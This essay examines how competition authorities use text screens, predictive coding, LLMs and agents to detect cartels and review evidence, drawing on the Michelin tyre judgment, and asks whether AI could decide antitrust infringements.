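The first reading also flagged 25 transcripts from the Brazilian airline GOL, 20 of them from 2012 to 2016. The researchers therefore focused on that firm and period, and went through 39 earnings calls by GOL and its main rival, LATAM. Both airlines repeatedly said the industry had too much capacity and that they were cutting their own, and GOL complained that smaller competitors were not following.

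Azevedo and colleagues consider this compelling evidence of an agreement that would probably be illegal in many countries. Part of it has an innocent explanation, because demand for flights fell in the later years and an airline with empty seats may cut capacity on its own. But falling demand doesn't explain why GOL kept telling investors what its rivals should do.

The researchers recommend a similar sequence for authorities. Experts would read the excerpts first, then the full transcripts that still look suspicious, and then everything the company and its competitors have said. The authority would decide whether to investigate only after these steps.

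### Scanning the news

Authorities in Chile and Colombia use software to scan the news, which can cover firms that hold no earnings calls. The five road builders probably hold none, but a local paper might report that the head of their trade association had urged members to stop bidding so low.

A journalist who reports a remark has selected it and may have shortened it, so an official would still need to find out exactly what the speaker said. A program that counts articles will also count one statement 20 times if 20 websites carry the same report.

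### From word counts to a raid on Michelin

The European Commission started its tyre investigation with a tool it had built to search earnings calls, without a complaint or a confession. When Michelin challenged the raid in court, the Commission had to explain how the tool worked. The archive it searched held more than 350,000 transcripts from almost 15,000 companies, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The transcripts covered 2004 to 2022, the same years as the study by Duso and colleagues, whose method was very similar to the Commission's.

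Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance* explains that the tool searched for nearly 100 word pairs about strategic decisions, such as "price discipline", and more than 400 about competitors' behaviour, such as "industry following". About half of the calls, some 175,000, contained at least one pair, so a single hit meant very little, but the main tyre makers stood out because they had many hits.

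Officials then read the tyre makers' calls to see what the speakers had meant. The Commission based its suspicion on this reading.

On 10 January 2024, the Commission ordered Michelin to submit to an inspection. It suspected that the main tyre makers had coordinated prices, especially wholesale prices, and had exchanged sensitive information partly through public channels. Between January and March, officials visited Michelin's offices, questioned several people, and copied the contents of the laptops, phones and storage devices they collected. The investigation also involved five other companies.

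### Michelin's objections

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-188/24* (2024) records that Michelin brought its action on 8 April 2024. The EU's General Court ruled on 9 July 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of the judgment sets out Michelin's two main claims: that the Commission had not given proper reasons for the inspection, and that it had violated the privacy of the company's premises.

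Michelin complained that the inspection decision was full of vague terms, such as "and/or", "including" and "at least". The court accepted these terms because the Commission can't be expected to know the exact legal category or dates of an infringement before it has investigated. An inspection decision must state what the inspectors are looking for, so that the firm knows how far it has to cooperate, but it doesn't have to disclose the evidence behind the suspicion.

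All the statements the Commission cited came from question-and-answer sessions. Michelin argued that it had to answer the analysts, so its answers couldn't be evidence of attempted collusion. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the court disagreed, holding that neither analysts' questions nor a legal duty to inform investors rules out suspicion. This puts managers in an awkward position, though they can usually explain their own prices without saying what the rest of the industry should do.

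The court also rejected the argument that a raid was disproportionate. The Commission can sometimes send written questions instead, but here it could not rule out that someone would hide or destroy the evidence.

### "Sufficiently serious" indications

An EU inspection is meant to check a suspicion the Commission already has, so the Commission must hold "sufficiently serious" indications of an infringement before it orders the raid. Inspectors may search only for documents related to that suspicion, and the Commission may not describe the suspicion more broadly than its evidence supports.

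The test is far easier to meet than the standard for a final decision against a firm. The indications don't have to prove an infringement, and they can have more than one possible meaning if the Commission's interpretation is plausible. The court also assesses them together, because several weak indications may reinforce one another.

If the firm gives reasons to doubt the evidence, the court has to examine it. The Commission submitted its material on the tyre makers with its defence, and the judges found it sufficient only for the main period of the suspected coordination. European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025) gives 16 January 2019 as the dividing line. For the main period, the Commission had statements that managers made at the time, and according to Ashurst's *General Court*, it relied largely on these to justify the raids.

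For the period before that date, the Commission relied on later statements that referred to earlier events. Squire Patton Boggs report that the court considered these insufficient. The Commission had also failed to identify any incriminating documents from the earlier period, according to Mondaq's *Fishing Expedition or Legitimate Dawn Raid*.

A later statement can be weak evidence of an agreement. If a hypothetical manager says in 2020 that tyre prices have been disciplined for years, the manager may be describing an old agreement, but the words would also fit a period in which each firm independently avoided a price war.

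The court annulled the decision for the earlier period, and the Commission can't use evidence from those years that it seized in the raid. This could reduce any eventual fine, since EU cartel fines depend partly on how long the infringement lasted. However, in the Symrise case, which Clifford Chance (2025) compare with Michelin's, the court upheld the whole decision.

The General Court did not decide whether the tyre makers had broken the law. In July 2025, Michelin said it did not intend to appeal, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025). Azevedo and colleagues still referred to the tyre investigation as a current case in March 2026.

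### Whether a flag would be enough

The judgment allows the Commission to start a case with a screen. Cartel Damage Claims' *Fear of talking* (2025) reports that the court found it reasonable to combine counting with manual review. The court did not have to decide whether the counts alone would have justified a raid, because the Commission had also relied on manual review.

An unusually high count could probably contribute to a suspicion, since the court considers all the indications together, but the count would be hard to defend as the only evidence. Managers in one industry may talk about prices more than others because analysts keep asking about them, which would raise the count just as signalling would. In a comparison of hundreds of industries, a few will also have high counts by chance.

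One advantage of a text screen over a bid screen is that officials can read the suspicious sentence it finds and present it to a court as evidence. The score that led them to the sentence then hardly matters. A rigged tender may contain no comparable text, so the authority might have to defend the statistic itself, and the Michelin judgment offers little guidance on how a court would respond.

Manual review is a safeguard only if the reviewers are willing to reject what the program finds. Harrington seems to have been willing, since he rejected 64% of the transcripts he audited. Alston & Bird report that the Commission saw no systemic problem in the earnings calls and that the exercise led to at least one investigation. An outsider would also need to know how many industries the Commission's reviewers had examined and dismissed to judge them in the same way.

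### Whether the Commission used AI

Some lawyers call the Commission's method AI, including Noerr's in *AI-assisted analysis of companies' public communications triggers EU Commission's antitrust Dawn Raids* (2025). Freshfields' *No safe harbour* describes it more precisely as an analysis of how often word pairs occur. On that description, the tool belongs at Level 1 of Eliot's scale, or at most Level 2, because it did no legal reasoning. People interpreted the statements and decided to raid the companies.

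The LLM that Azevedo and colleagues used is closer to Level 3. They prompted it to judge whether a company was trying to coordinate with its competitors, which is similar to the question a cartel lawyer would ask. It still had no power to start an investigation.

A court that accepts word counts might still reject an LLM's score, or require the authority to show how stable the score is. Anyone can check whether the words "price discipline" appear in a transcript, but the LLM gave the same transcript different scores on different runs. About 86% of the transcripts it flagged on the first run fell below the threshold once the researchers averaged 11 scores for each.

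On the other hand, a fixed list of phrases is easier for companies to evade than an LLM. Squire Patton Boggs advises companies to train their managers and replace language that could suggest signalling with "antitrust-sensitive phrasing". Customers benefit if managers stop signalling as a result, even though the tool finds less. But if managers send the same signals in new words, an LLM is more likely to detect them.

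Before authorities bring cases based on public statements, Azevedo and colleagues want them to publish guidelines on what companies should avoid saying. The guidelines would give honest firms fair warning and make it harder for firms that ignored them to claim ignorance.

### Judges who decide before the search

Michelin got its ruling 18 months after the Commission ordered the raid. The General Court considers that a full review afterwards compensates for the lack of a warrant beforehand. That is only partly convincing, because a later judgment can stop the Commission from using a document but can't undo the search.

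In the United States, the DOJ needs a warrant from a judge to search a firm's offices for evidence of a crime. The judge must find probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as "a fair probability" of finding such evidence in a particular place. Brazil's authority, CADE, also needs a court warrant to search a firm and seize documents.

A warrant protects the firm before the raid, but the judge normally hears only from the authority, since notifying the firm would warn it of the inspection. No one is there to tell the judge that a screen often raises false alarms. Michelin's lawyers could challenge the Commission's evidence in detail, but only after the inspection.

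An American warrant based only on earnings calls would be unusual. Azevedo and colleagues know of no DOJ case over public announcements in the past thirty years. The Federal Trade Commission has been somewhat more active. In 2010 it relied partly on U-Haul's earnings calls to accuse the company of inviting a competitor to collude, and the case settled.

The closest American precedent on how to treat a flag may be *Florida v. Harris* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that a trained drug-sniffing dog's alert can give the police probable cause to search a vehicle. The Court did not require records of the dog's mistakes in the field. It considered controlled tests a better measure of reliability, though the defendant may challenge them.

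This reasoning would be risky for a bid screen, because most of its flags can be wrong when rigging is rare, even if it did well in tests. A judge asked to approve a search of the five road builders' offices would also need an estimate of how common rigging is in their province.

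## Reviewing evidence and preparing a case

A dawn raid or a large merger can leave an authority with millions of documents. Business communication has moved from email to chat since the pandemic, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving antitrust enforcement with modern technology*. The fund, which pays for computer upgrades across the US government, is putting $45.5 million into better tools for the DOJ's Antitrust Division, including review platforms that use AI. The project began in January 2024, and the fund lists it as behind schedule.

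Suppose inspectors have copied a million files from the five road builders. At 50 files an hour, one official would need 20,000 hours, or about twelve working years, to read them all. Most concern payroll, holidays and asphalt deliveries, and perhaps one in twenty has anything to do with the suspected cartel. Software can pick out the files that officials should read.

### From a million files to a readable pile

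The usual method is older than ChatGPT, and American lawyers call it predictive coding or technology-assisted review. The Justice Department has published a model agreement with detailed steps for firms that use this method to answer a demand for documents. An authority can follow much the same steps with files it has seized.

Firms first collect all files from the relevant people. The agreement bars them from filtering these files with search terms before the software reviews them. If search terms kept 80% of the relevant files and the software found 91% of those, overall recall would be only 73%, though the firm could truthfully report 91% recall for the software.

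Next, a program removes duplicates by calculating a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each file. Identical files have the same hash, so the program can keep one copy. The agreement also requires a record of everyone who had a copy. In a cartel case, that record can matter more than the file because it may show that a builder's draft bid was on a rival's laptop. Two versions that differ by one character get different hashes, so both remain. Schrepel and Groza reported in 2024 that Canada's Competition Bureau had used language processing to group such near-copies.

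Lawyers who know the case read a random sample of files, called a seed set, and mark each one relevant or irrelevant. A program learns which words tend to appear in relevant files and scores the remaining files. The lawyers correct some of its results and train it again, usually over several rounds. With an LLM, they can instead write instructions describing what counts as relevant.

According to the agreement, text-based software often handles spreadsheets, slides and scanned handwriting badly. People have to review those files unless the firm can show that its software sorts them properly. Files with a lot of foreign-language text need a separate process, in which native speakers check the training.

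Officials read the files that the software selects. They also read a random sample of the files it discards, because otherwise they would not know what it missed.

### Estimating what the software missed

Suppose the software selects 60,000 of the million files, and officials find that 48,000 of them, or 80%, are relevant. They then read a sample of 2,000 of the 940,000 discarded files and find that 10, or 0.5%, are relevant, which implies about 4,700 relevant files among all the discards.

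- Recall = 48,000 / (48,000 + 4,700) = about 91%

The estimate is based on only ten files, and another random sample might have contained six or fifteen. The table gives 95% confidence intervals to account for this variation between samples.

| Relevant files found among the discards | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in a sample of 2,000 | 4,700 (2,300 to 8,600) | 91% (85% to 96%) |
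| 40 in a sample of 8,000 | 4,700 (3,400 to 6,400) | 91% (88% to 93%) |
| 15 in a sample of 2,000 | 7,050 (3,900 to 11,600) | 87% (81% to 92%) |

The sample in the second row takes four times as much reading and roughly halves the uncertainty. The third row shows the result if tired reviewers overlooked five of the fifteen relevant files in the original sample. The intervals don't account for such mistakes, or for mistakes in judging the 60,000 selected files.

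Recall also counts every relevant file equally. Most of the 48,000 may be routine tender papers, while the case could depend on one message in which a manager tells a rival, "You take the bridge, we'll take the bypass." If the software discarded that message, a sample of 2,000 would have a 1 in 470 chance of including it.

Such a message is also easier to miss than the average relevant file. It is short and mentions neither a price nor a tender, so it contains little that a program trained on tender papers would recognize as relevant. A second copy on the rival's phone wouldn't help much, because the program would probably give the same words the same low score.

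Officials should therefore read the ten files as well as count them. If all ten are public tender notices, the software has probably discarded little of value. If one is a private message between two builders, the best estimate is that the discards contain about 470 more like it, and the officials should search again by another method.

### What authorities have built

Greece's competition authority uses software to search for contact between companies. According to Schrepel's *Computational Antitrust*, the software extracts emails from seized files, stores them in a database and applies fixed rules to link them to the companies under investigation. It then scores the certainty that two companies wrote to each other directly.

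The tool uses data about the emails, such as who sent them, so code words don't defeat it. But managers can still avoid it by phoning each other. Two builders who emailed each other may also have been discussing a lawful joint bid or a borrowed machine, so an official has to read the emails to find out.

Richard May, a competition expert at the OECD writing in a personal capacity, reports in *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities* (2026) that Lithuania has tested document-review platforms on evidence from dawn raids. Groza describes the Lithuanian platform as capable of "contextual, emotional, and behavioral analysis". Emotional analysis calls for the most caution, because a manager may sound nervous for reasons unrelated to a cartel. It could help an official choose what to read next, but it would be very weak evidence.

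Austria already uses language models on foreign-language evidence and is looking into similar tools for seized files. A mistranslation could change a case. For example, the Italian word *intesa* can mean an ordinary understanding or the kind of agreement that competition law forbids. Machine translation is good enough for deciding which emails to examine, but a fluent speaker should check any sentence the authority plans to quote in its charges.

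COMPASS (Competition AI Secure System) is a generative AI platform that Canada's Competition Bureau is developing for large case files. It summarises documents and analyses computer code, which could be useful when the main evidence is a pricing program. The bureau is developing its own system to process sensitive information securely and avoid the limitations of outside models.

France's RAG system searches past cases, so it helps officials research the law rather than examine what the suspects wrote. An official could ask how the authority had treated earlier claims that similar costs explained similar bids. The authority publishes the underlying database, which has more than 6,200 documents dating back to 1988, in machine-readable form. A suspect's lawyers could therefore build a similar tool, and researchers could test whether such a system finds the right decisions. Outsiders can't do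 this with COMPASS because the case files are confidential.

Schrepel's descriptions of these tools include no error rates or figures for time saved. May suggests that authorities measure the average resources they use to review a set of documents. That would be useful, but a tool can also save time by discarding relevant documents. An authority could test for this by running the software on a closed case and checking where it ranks the documents cited in the final decision. For example, if the software ranked the email that proved the cartel 150,000th, officials who read only the top 60,000 documents would have missed it.

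### When merging firms search their own files

In the United States, the DOJ or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can respond to a merger notification with a "second request", a demand for far more information. The firms can't complete the deal until they have substantially complied, as ComplexDiscovery's *FTC Updates Model Second Request Introductory Guide* explains. The firms search their own files, and they have an incentive to overlook damaging documents.

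Antitrust agencies regulate how firms search their documents. Kroll Ontrack's *DOJ Antitrust Division Issues New Model Second Request* quotes the DOJ's instructions for firms that use predictive coding. Subject-matter experts must review the training documents, the firm must report recall and precision, and the DOJ must be able to examine samples of the documents the software discarded.

Under the Justice Department's model agreement, the firm draws five random samples from the documents the software discarded, and the department picks one or two to read. This makes it harder for a firm to prepare a sample with no relevant documents. The reading usually takes officials less than a day. If they find relevant documents, they discuss with the firm whether it has to search further. The firm can't remove documents the software selected unless they are legally privileged or the department agrees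 in writing. The agreement leaves the required recall blank, to be settled case by case, and the department may depart from the model.

The FTC asks firms to describe how they used the software, how they chose and checked the seed set, and how many documents people reviewed, according to KPMG. In 2022 KPMG found no official FTC position on whether firms that used search terms to exclude documents before running the software had to test the excluded documents.

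These rules suit software that learns from marked examples. An LLM working from written instructions may have no seed set for an expert to review. An agency would instead want to see the instructions and know whether small changes in wording alter the results. Sampling the discarded documents works for either method because it checks for relevant documents the software missed.

Practitioners have disagreed about whether LLMs are ready for this work. The experts in JD Supra's *Legal Technology in Second Requests* thought it was too soon to rely fully on LLMs to select documents, because of cost, accuracy and security. Lighthouse's *AI in Action* reports that the company's predictive and generative AI has been through many reviews "without pushback from the DOJ or FTC". However, Lighthouse sells these services, and the lack of agency objections doesn't show that the software found every relevant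 document.

In 2026 the DOJ's public statements on second requests were more about merging firms' conduct than their software. The acting head of the Antitrust Division warned firms not to "play games with documents and data", according to Mondaq's *No Games in Merger Review*. In July the DOJ announced a return to targeted second requests, in which firms hand over the most important material first. The DOJ may then close the investigation, narrow the request or require everything it requested. The announcement doesn't mention AI, but the change makes recall in the first batch more important, because the DOJ may close the case before anyone finds a key document that the firm's software missed.

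A DOJ official said in May 2026 that the department also uses AI itself, according to an MLex report described in ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ Antitrust Division's Reported AI Use Raises the eDiscovery Bar* (2026). ComplexDiscovery expects firms to ask how the government trained its models and how many false positives they produce. That request would be fair, because the department asks firms for similar figures.

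US agencies give different accounts of whether their own AI tools affect people's rights. The Justice Department acknowledges in its *AI Inventory*, updated in January 2025, that its staff use litigation software with AI features in contexts that affect people's rights. The FTC states in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-25-21* (2025) that it uses no AI tools that affect safety or rights. It would be hard to say this of any tool that ranks evidence, because the ranking can determine whether a lawyer ever reads the document that would clear a firm, even though the tool does not decide guilt.

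### Agents that search, summarise and draft

May knows of authorities that use AI agents to help detect and analyse possible infringements, but doesn't name them. The examples from named authorities are more modest. Luxembourg has agents for labelling documents, and Spain has a multi-agent system that combines signals from several detection models. Canada's Competition Bureau writes in *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) that Canada is "exploring" agents that would examine how websites steer consumers' choices. None of these examples involves an agent that takes a cartel file from search to draft charges.

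With separate tools, an official sees the search results, chooses which files to summarise, compares the summaries with the files and then writes the draft. An agent could do all of this and return only the draft. Suppose it writes that the five builders agreed in March to take turns winning, and cites three genuine emails, but its search missed an April email in which one builder refused to take part. An official who checks only the citations will find them correct and won't notice that the April email is missing.

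One advantage of an agent over a single ranking of the files is that it can search again using what it finds. If it discovers that the builders call their rotation "the usual order", it can search for that phrase. But this flexibility can also make the search one-sided, because an agent that has found one suspicious email may look only for more. The authority could give a second agent the task of finding evidence that the builders set their prices independently.

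The agent should also stop after the search, before it summarises anything, because later steps can't recover a document the search missed. A log of its searches and the files it opened would let an official notice, for example, that it had skipped all the chat messages from April.

Such an agent is at Level 3 on Eliot's scale, with or without the stop. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an official who takes part in the search is a collaborator (Level 2) rather than an approver (Level 4).

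### Privileged and confidential files

Legal privilege protects certain communications between a firm and its lawyers. In a second request, the firm removes privileged documents before the agency sees them, but after a raid, the authority may already hold copies. If 2% of a million seized files are privileged and a filter catches 95% of them, it misses 1,000 privileged files.

A separate team should filter out privileged emails before officials load the files into an LLM system. If officials remove the emails later, the legal advice may survive in summaries or in the search index. The team also has to apply the privilege rules of the right jurisdiction. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's top court refused to extend privilege to advice from in-house lawyers in Commission investigations, whereas American law generally protects such advice.

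Case files also contain trade secrets, such as future prices and the names of customers, and leaking these to a competitor could weaken competition. May warns that confidential data can leak when staff enter it in a prompt or when a supplier uses it to train a model, and that storing it abroad increases the risk. Staff may also use unapproved tools, including ones controlled by a firm that the authority is investigating. Security was among the concerns that some authorities raised in 2025, according to Global Competition Review's *AI ubiquitous in global antitrust enforcement, report finds* (2025). Some authorities have since written rules on what may be entered into a model.

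### Evidence that helps the suspects

A review can also miss exculpatory documents, which help the suspect. If lawyers train the software mainly on incriminating emails, it will learn to find more of those. The best evidence for an innocent builder may be a spreadsheet that calculates its bid from its own costs, and such software often handles spreadsheets badly.

Overall recall can hide this problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 52,700 relevant files support the builders' defence and the software misses 600 of them. Recall for those files is 40%, even though overall recall is 91%. Officials should mark helpful and harmful files separately during training and estimate recall for each group.

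Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose important evidence that favours the defendant. They may unintentionally fail in that duty if software has left such evidence among 940,000 discarded documents. Giving the defence access to the files helps only if its lawyers can search them. Groza reports that Hungary provides access to case files through virtual data rooms, and a good search tool there would let a firm look for evidence the authority missed.

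### A false summary in the file

Suppose a builder emails a rival, "We can't go along with your price," and an LLM summarizes the email as a discussion of a common price. The summary is close enough to the email to seem believable, but it leaves out the refusal. If one summary in 200 had an error this serious, then out of 60,000 summaries, 300 would have one.

The error can then spread if an official copies the summary into a chronology and an agent uses the chronology to draft the charges. A year later, a colleague working on another case might find both documents in the authority's database. They would seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same false summary. May warns that incorrect information could enter internal databases in this way and distort what the authority knows.

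He also suggests that the danger could grow as models improve, because staff who rarely see a mistake may stop checking for them. An authority could test this by planting a few false summaries and counting how many its staff catch. It can limit the spread of errors by labelling machine-written text, keeping that text out of later searches for evidence, and requiring every factual claim in the charges to cite an original document that an official has read.

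## Whether AI could decide that a firm broke the law

Once the authority has its evidence, someone has to decide whether the five road builders broke the law. A wrong decision can lead to large fines for innocent firms, and in the EU their customers can rely on the Commission's finding when they claim damages.

To find that the builders infringed Article 101, the European Commission has to show that they are separate firms, since branches of one group may coordinate freely. It must also show that they agreed to coordinate, or at least knowingly replaced competition with cooperation. The coordination must have had the object or effect of restricting competition and been capable of affecting trade between EU countries. The builders can still defend their agreement by proving that it brought benefits, that customers got a fair share of them, that every restriction was necessary and that enough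 competition remained.

Under Article 102, which covers firms acting alone, the Commission has to show that a firm dominated a market and abused its position. How much of this work a machine could do depends largely on whether the law condemns the conduct itself or only its effects.

### Conduct that is illegal in itself

American courts treat price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation between competitors as illegal "per se". The prosecutor has to prove that the firms made the agreement, but not that prices rose. EU law has a similar category, restrictions "by object", although in theory the firms can still argue that the agreement had benefits.

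| Question about the road builders | What software could do | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Are they separate firms? | Look up their owners in company registers | Whether a large minority shareholder controls one of them |
| Did they agree? | Match messages and meetings with bids | What an ambiguous message meant, and whether a witness is honest |
| Was it bid rigging? | Compare the agreement with earlier cases | Whether it was really a lawful joint bid |
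| How long did it last? | Build a timeline | Whether a six-month silence means that the cartel had stopped |

If one builder wrote to another, "You take the bridge, we'll take the bypass," and their bids matched the message, applying the rule against bid rigging would be easy. GPT-5 applied a clear rule without error in 200 runs when people had already established the facts. Establishing the facts is harder. A builder that confesses first may exaggerate what the others did, because its immunity depends on giving the authority useful evidence. An LLM can look for contradictions in the builder's story, but a consistent story may still be false.

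Without messages or a confession, the authority would have only the pattern of bids. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. The court commissioned its own experts, who found that features of the market could explain the prices, and it annulled the finding that the producers had coordinated their announced prices. If a screen gave the road builders a 95% probability of collusion, that score alone would not meet this test, because it doesn't rule out an innocent cause such as a shared asphalt plant.

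Even the label "price fixing" can be contested. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a system that let thousands of composers license their songs together for one fee. The Court accepted that this was literally price fixing but did not treat it as automatically illegal, because no composer could alone sell a single licence for a huge catalogue. A program that looked for competitors charging a common price would have classified the system as illegal.

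### Conduct judged by its effects

Suppose the company that sells 80% of the province's asphalt offers builders 10% off every purchase if they buy asphalt only from it. The discount saves the builders money but could also keep new suppliers out.

One builder needs 1,000 tonnes a year at a list price of €100 a tonne, so it pays €90,000 with the discount. A new supplier could provide only part of the 1,000 tonnes, perhaps because it has no plant near some of the sites. If the builder bought from the new supplier, it would lose the discount on the rest.

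| Tonnes the new supplier could provide | Cost of the rest without the discount | Most the new supplier could charge per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | €70,000 | €67 |
| 400 | €60,000 | €75 |
| 500 | €50,000 | €80 |

If the dominant company's own cost is €75 a tonne, an equally efficient newcomer would lose money with 300 tonnes of the builder's business and make a profit with 500. A program could do this arithmetic perfectly, but someone has to estimate from incomplete evidence how much of that business a newcomer could have won.

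The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 in a case about rebates to computer makers. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022, partly because Intel's evidence raised doubts about the Commission's estimate of how much of Dell's demand a rival could have won. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024.

The asphalt case could end at market definition, before anyone calculates a price, because the company is probably not dominant if builders can easily buy from the neighbouring province. If it is dominant, the authority still has to weigh the builders' savings now against the risk of higher prices later if newcomers give up. More data would improve the estimates of both, but wouldn't determine how many euros of certain savings justify a 10% risk of a lasting monopoly.

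American courts judge such conduct under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The defendant can then show a benefit, and the plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court divided five to four over whether the shops that accept a credit card and the people who carry it belong in one market. The majority held that they do, and ruled for American Express because the plaintiffs had shown harm only on the shops' side. All nine justices had the same evidence, so reading it more carefully would not have settled their disagreement.

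### The case for more automation

In *Antitrust by Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2023) argue that authorities can no longer keep up with markets just by hiring more staff. They counted about 600 antitrust staff at the FTC, 750 at the DOJ's Antitrust Division and 850 at the Commission's competition department. A study they cite found that prices set by software on Amazon fluctuated ten times as much as prices set by people. They suggest a sensible test for replacing a person with software, which is whether it does the task better than trained people do. The software wouldn't need to be perfect, since officials aren't either.

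Human decisions are slow. The Google Shopping case took more than seven years, according to Paul, Weiss. Computers also let an authority use more evidence than any team could read. *Computational Antitrust* reports that the Commission analysed 1.7 billion search queries in Google Shopping and examined 2.7 million documents when Bayer took over Monsanto. But much of an investigation is spent demanding data, waiting for replies and hearing the firm. Automating the final decision would not shorten those steps unless the authority also gave the firm less time to respond.

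Another argument for automation is consistency. Lim (2021) writes that judges have "extraordinary discretion" over economic theory and data, and that changing ideologies have influenced them to shape antitrust law in "erratic ways". *Computational Antitrust* cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that human judgment is "noisy", so two officials can read the same file and disagree for no good reason. A conventional program with fixed settings gives the same answer for the same file every time, although an LLM may not.

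Coglianese and Lai's evidence that algorithms are accurate comes from fields other than antitrust. Machine learning improved detection of water pollution violations by up to six times compared with other methods, and more than doubled detection of symptomless COVID-19 cases at the Greek border. In both fields, officials could check a prediction by testing the water or the traveller, but no laboratory test can show whether a discount was an abuse.

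Coglianese and Lai recommend starting with low-stakes uses. They think algorithms can help choose whom to investigate even when the results can't support a judgment of anticompetitive behaviour. *Computational Antitrust* predicts that computational methods will eventually take over a large part of the legal system, but leaves open how far their results alone could justify a decision.

Rules that consist mainly of numbers are the best candidates for automated findings. For example, the EU requires firms to notify a merger if their turnover exceeds certain thresholds. Software could compare the firms' turnover with the thresholds and check whether they had notified the deal before completing it. A person might still have to decide whether buying 35% of a company gave the buyer control of it.

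### New conduct and disputed aims

Competition law provides few past decisions for training an AI system. The Commission's 225 enforcement decisions in two decades cover everything from cartels to software licences, so there may be only a handful on any one kind of abuse.

The hardest cases often involve new conduct. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi 2026) lists recent American lawsuits over pricing software in rental housing, hotels and health insurance. One trial court applied the rule of reason to software that recommends rents to competing landlords (*RealPage*, 2023), while another applied the per se rule (*Yardi*, 2024). A program trained on older price-fixing cases would have had to choose between these rules without a precedent that settled the question.

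Courts also change how they judge familiar kinds of conduct. From 1911, American courts treated agreements in which a manufacturer set the minimum prices shops could charge as automatically illegal. In *Leegin* (2007), the Supreme Court abandoned that rule by five votes to four and told courts to examine the effects of each agreement. A model trained on the previous century of cases would have predicted the opposite result with high confidence.

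Coglianese and Lai acknowledge that an algorithm needs a precise, mathematically stated goal. Antitrust has no agreed goal of that kind. Some people want authorities to consider only prices and quality for consumers, while others also care about workers, small firms or the political power of large companies. Suppose a merger of two asphalt companies would lower prices by 2%, cut wages at their plants and drive three small suppliers out of business. A program that counts only prices would approve the merger, but one that also counts wages and small suppliers might not, depending on the weights its designers chose.

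This weakens Lim's hope that computation could steady a field with so much ideological disagreement. The program would apply one side's view more consistently, but people would still dispute that view. But *Computational Antitrust* points out that an authority can reveal how a program works, which it can't do with human reasoning. If the authority published the weight the program gave to wages, people could at least argue about the number.

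### Repeating the same mistake

Suppose officials review 100 lawful joint bids by small builders and wrongly condemn ten of them roughly at random. Similar cases then have different outcomes, and a lawyer defending the next joint bid can cite the 90 approvals. A program might also wrongly condemn ten because it has learned to condemn every joint bid between firms that share a supplier. The next firms that share a supplier would then have no approval of a similar bid to cite. Other builders in that position may also stop bidding jointly, and the province would not know it had lost their offers.

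Once someone finds a systematic mistake, it is easier to correct in a program than in an official's judgment. Engineers can change the program and rerun all the old cases to see which results change, but they can't do this with an official who has retired. People usually find such a mistake only when a firm judged to have broken the law wins an appeal or an outsider tests the program.

### Choosing how sure to be

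Suppose a model estimates that there is a 60% probability that the asphalt company broke the law. Someone has to decide whether 60% is enough. Let p be that probability, C the harm from condemning an innocent firm and A the harm from clearing a guilty one. Condemning the firm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and clearing it has an expected cost of p × A. Condemning it therefore does less expected harm when:

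- p > C / (C + A)

| View of the two errors | Threshold | Result for the asphalt company at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly clearing is three times as bad | 25% | Condemned |
| Both are equally bad | 50% | Condemned |
| Wrongly condemning is three times as bad | 75% | Cleared |
| Wrongly condemning is ten times as bad | 91% | Cleared |

The model and the evidence are the same in every row. The last row follows the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A programmer who leaves the software at a default of 50% has also made a choice, because that setting weights the two errors equally.

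Easterbrook argued that markets gradually correct a wrongful acquittal, while a wrongful condemnation can last. This supports a high threshold for discounts. Jonathan Baker, another American antitrust scholar, replied in 2015 that such reasoning relies too heavily on new competitors eroding market power. If the asphalt company's discount could keep newcomers out for twenty years, A would be much larger and the threshold should fall. The dispute matters less for sham bids, so one threshold for all types of conduct would be hard to justify.

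The law limits which threshold an authority can choose. An American jury may convict only if it has no reasonable doubt, and EU courts give the firm the benefit of the doubt. An authority couldn't lawfully set the threshold for condemning firms at 25% just because it considered cartels very harmful.

The 60% may also be wrong. If the model learned from the authority's past decisions, it predicts what the authority would have decided, not whether the firm broke the law. If the authority had always been too hard on discounts, the model would learn to be too hard on them as well, and it would still score well when tested against the authority's other decisions.

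### What an accused firm could ask to see

The authority bears the burden of proving the infringement, so a firm shouldn't have to prove that a model is wrong. The firm could ask how often the model was wrong in similar cases, and which fact each result is supposed to prove. But in practice, a high score from the model could reverse the burden if officials began by asking the suspected firms to explain it. The firms might then have to prove that they never met, which is much harder than answering evidence of a particular meeting.

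After receiving a statement of objections, a firm can examine the evidence the Commission has collected, including evidence in the firm's favour, as PYMNTS explains. This right doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents. A screen that only prompted an investigation might count as internal, and the Commission explained its search tool to Michelin only after the company had gone to court. However, when the Commission orders a study from outside experts for a case, its 2005 notice on access to the file lets firms see the results, the instructions to the experts and the method. If a model's output is part of the proof, a firm has a strong argument that it needs the same information, along with the input data and a record of any settings or prompts.

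The leading case on a firm's right to be heard about a model is *Commission v UPS* (2019). The Commission had blocked UPS's takeover of its rival TNT, relying partly on an econometric model that predicted the effect on prices. It changed the model during the case and didn't show UPS the final version, which it had finished more than two months before the decision. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the decision, but by then FedEx had bought TNT. UPS only had to prove that it might have defended itself better, not that the result would have been different.

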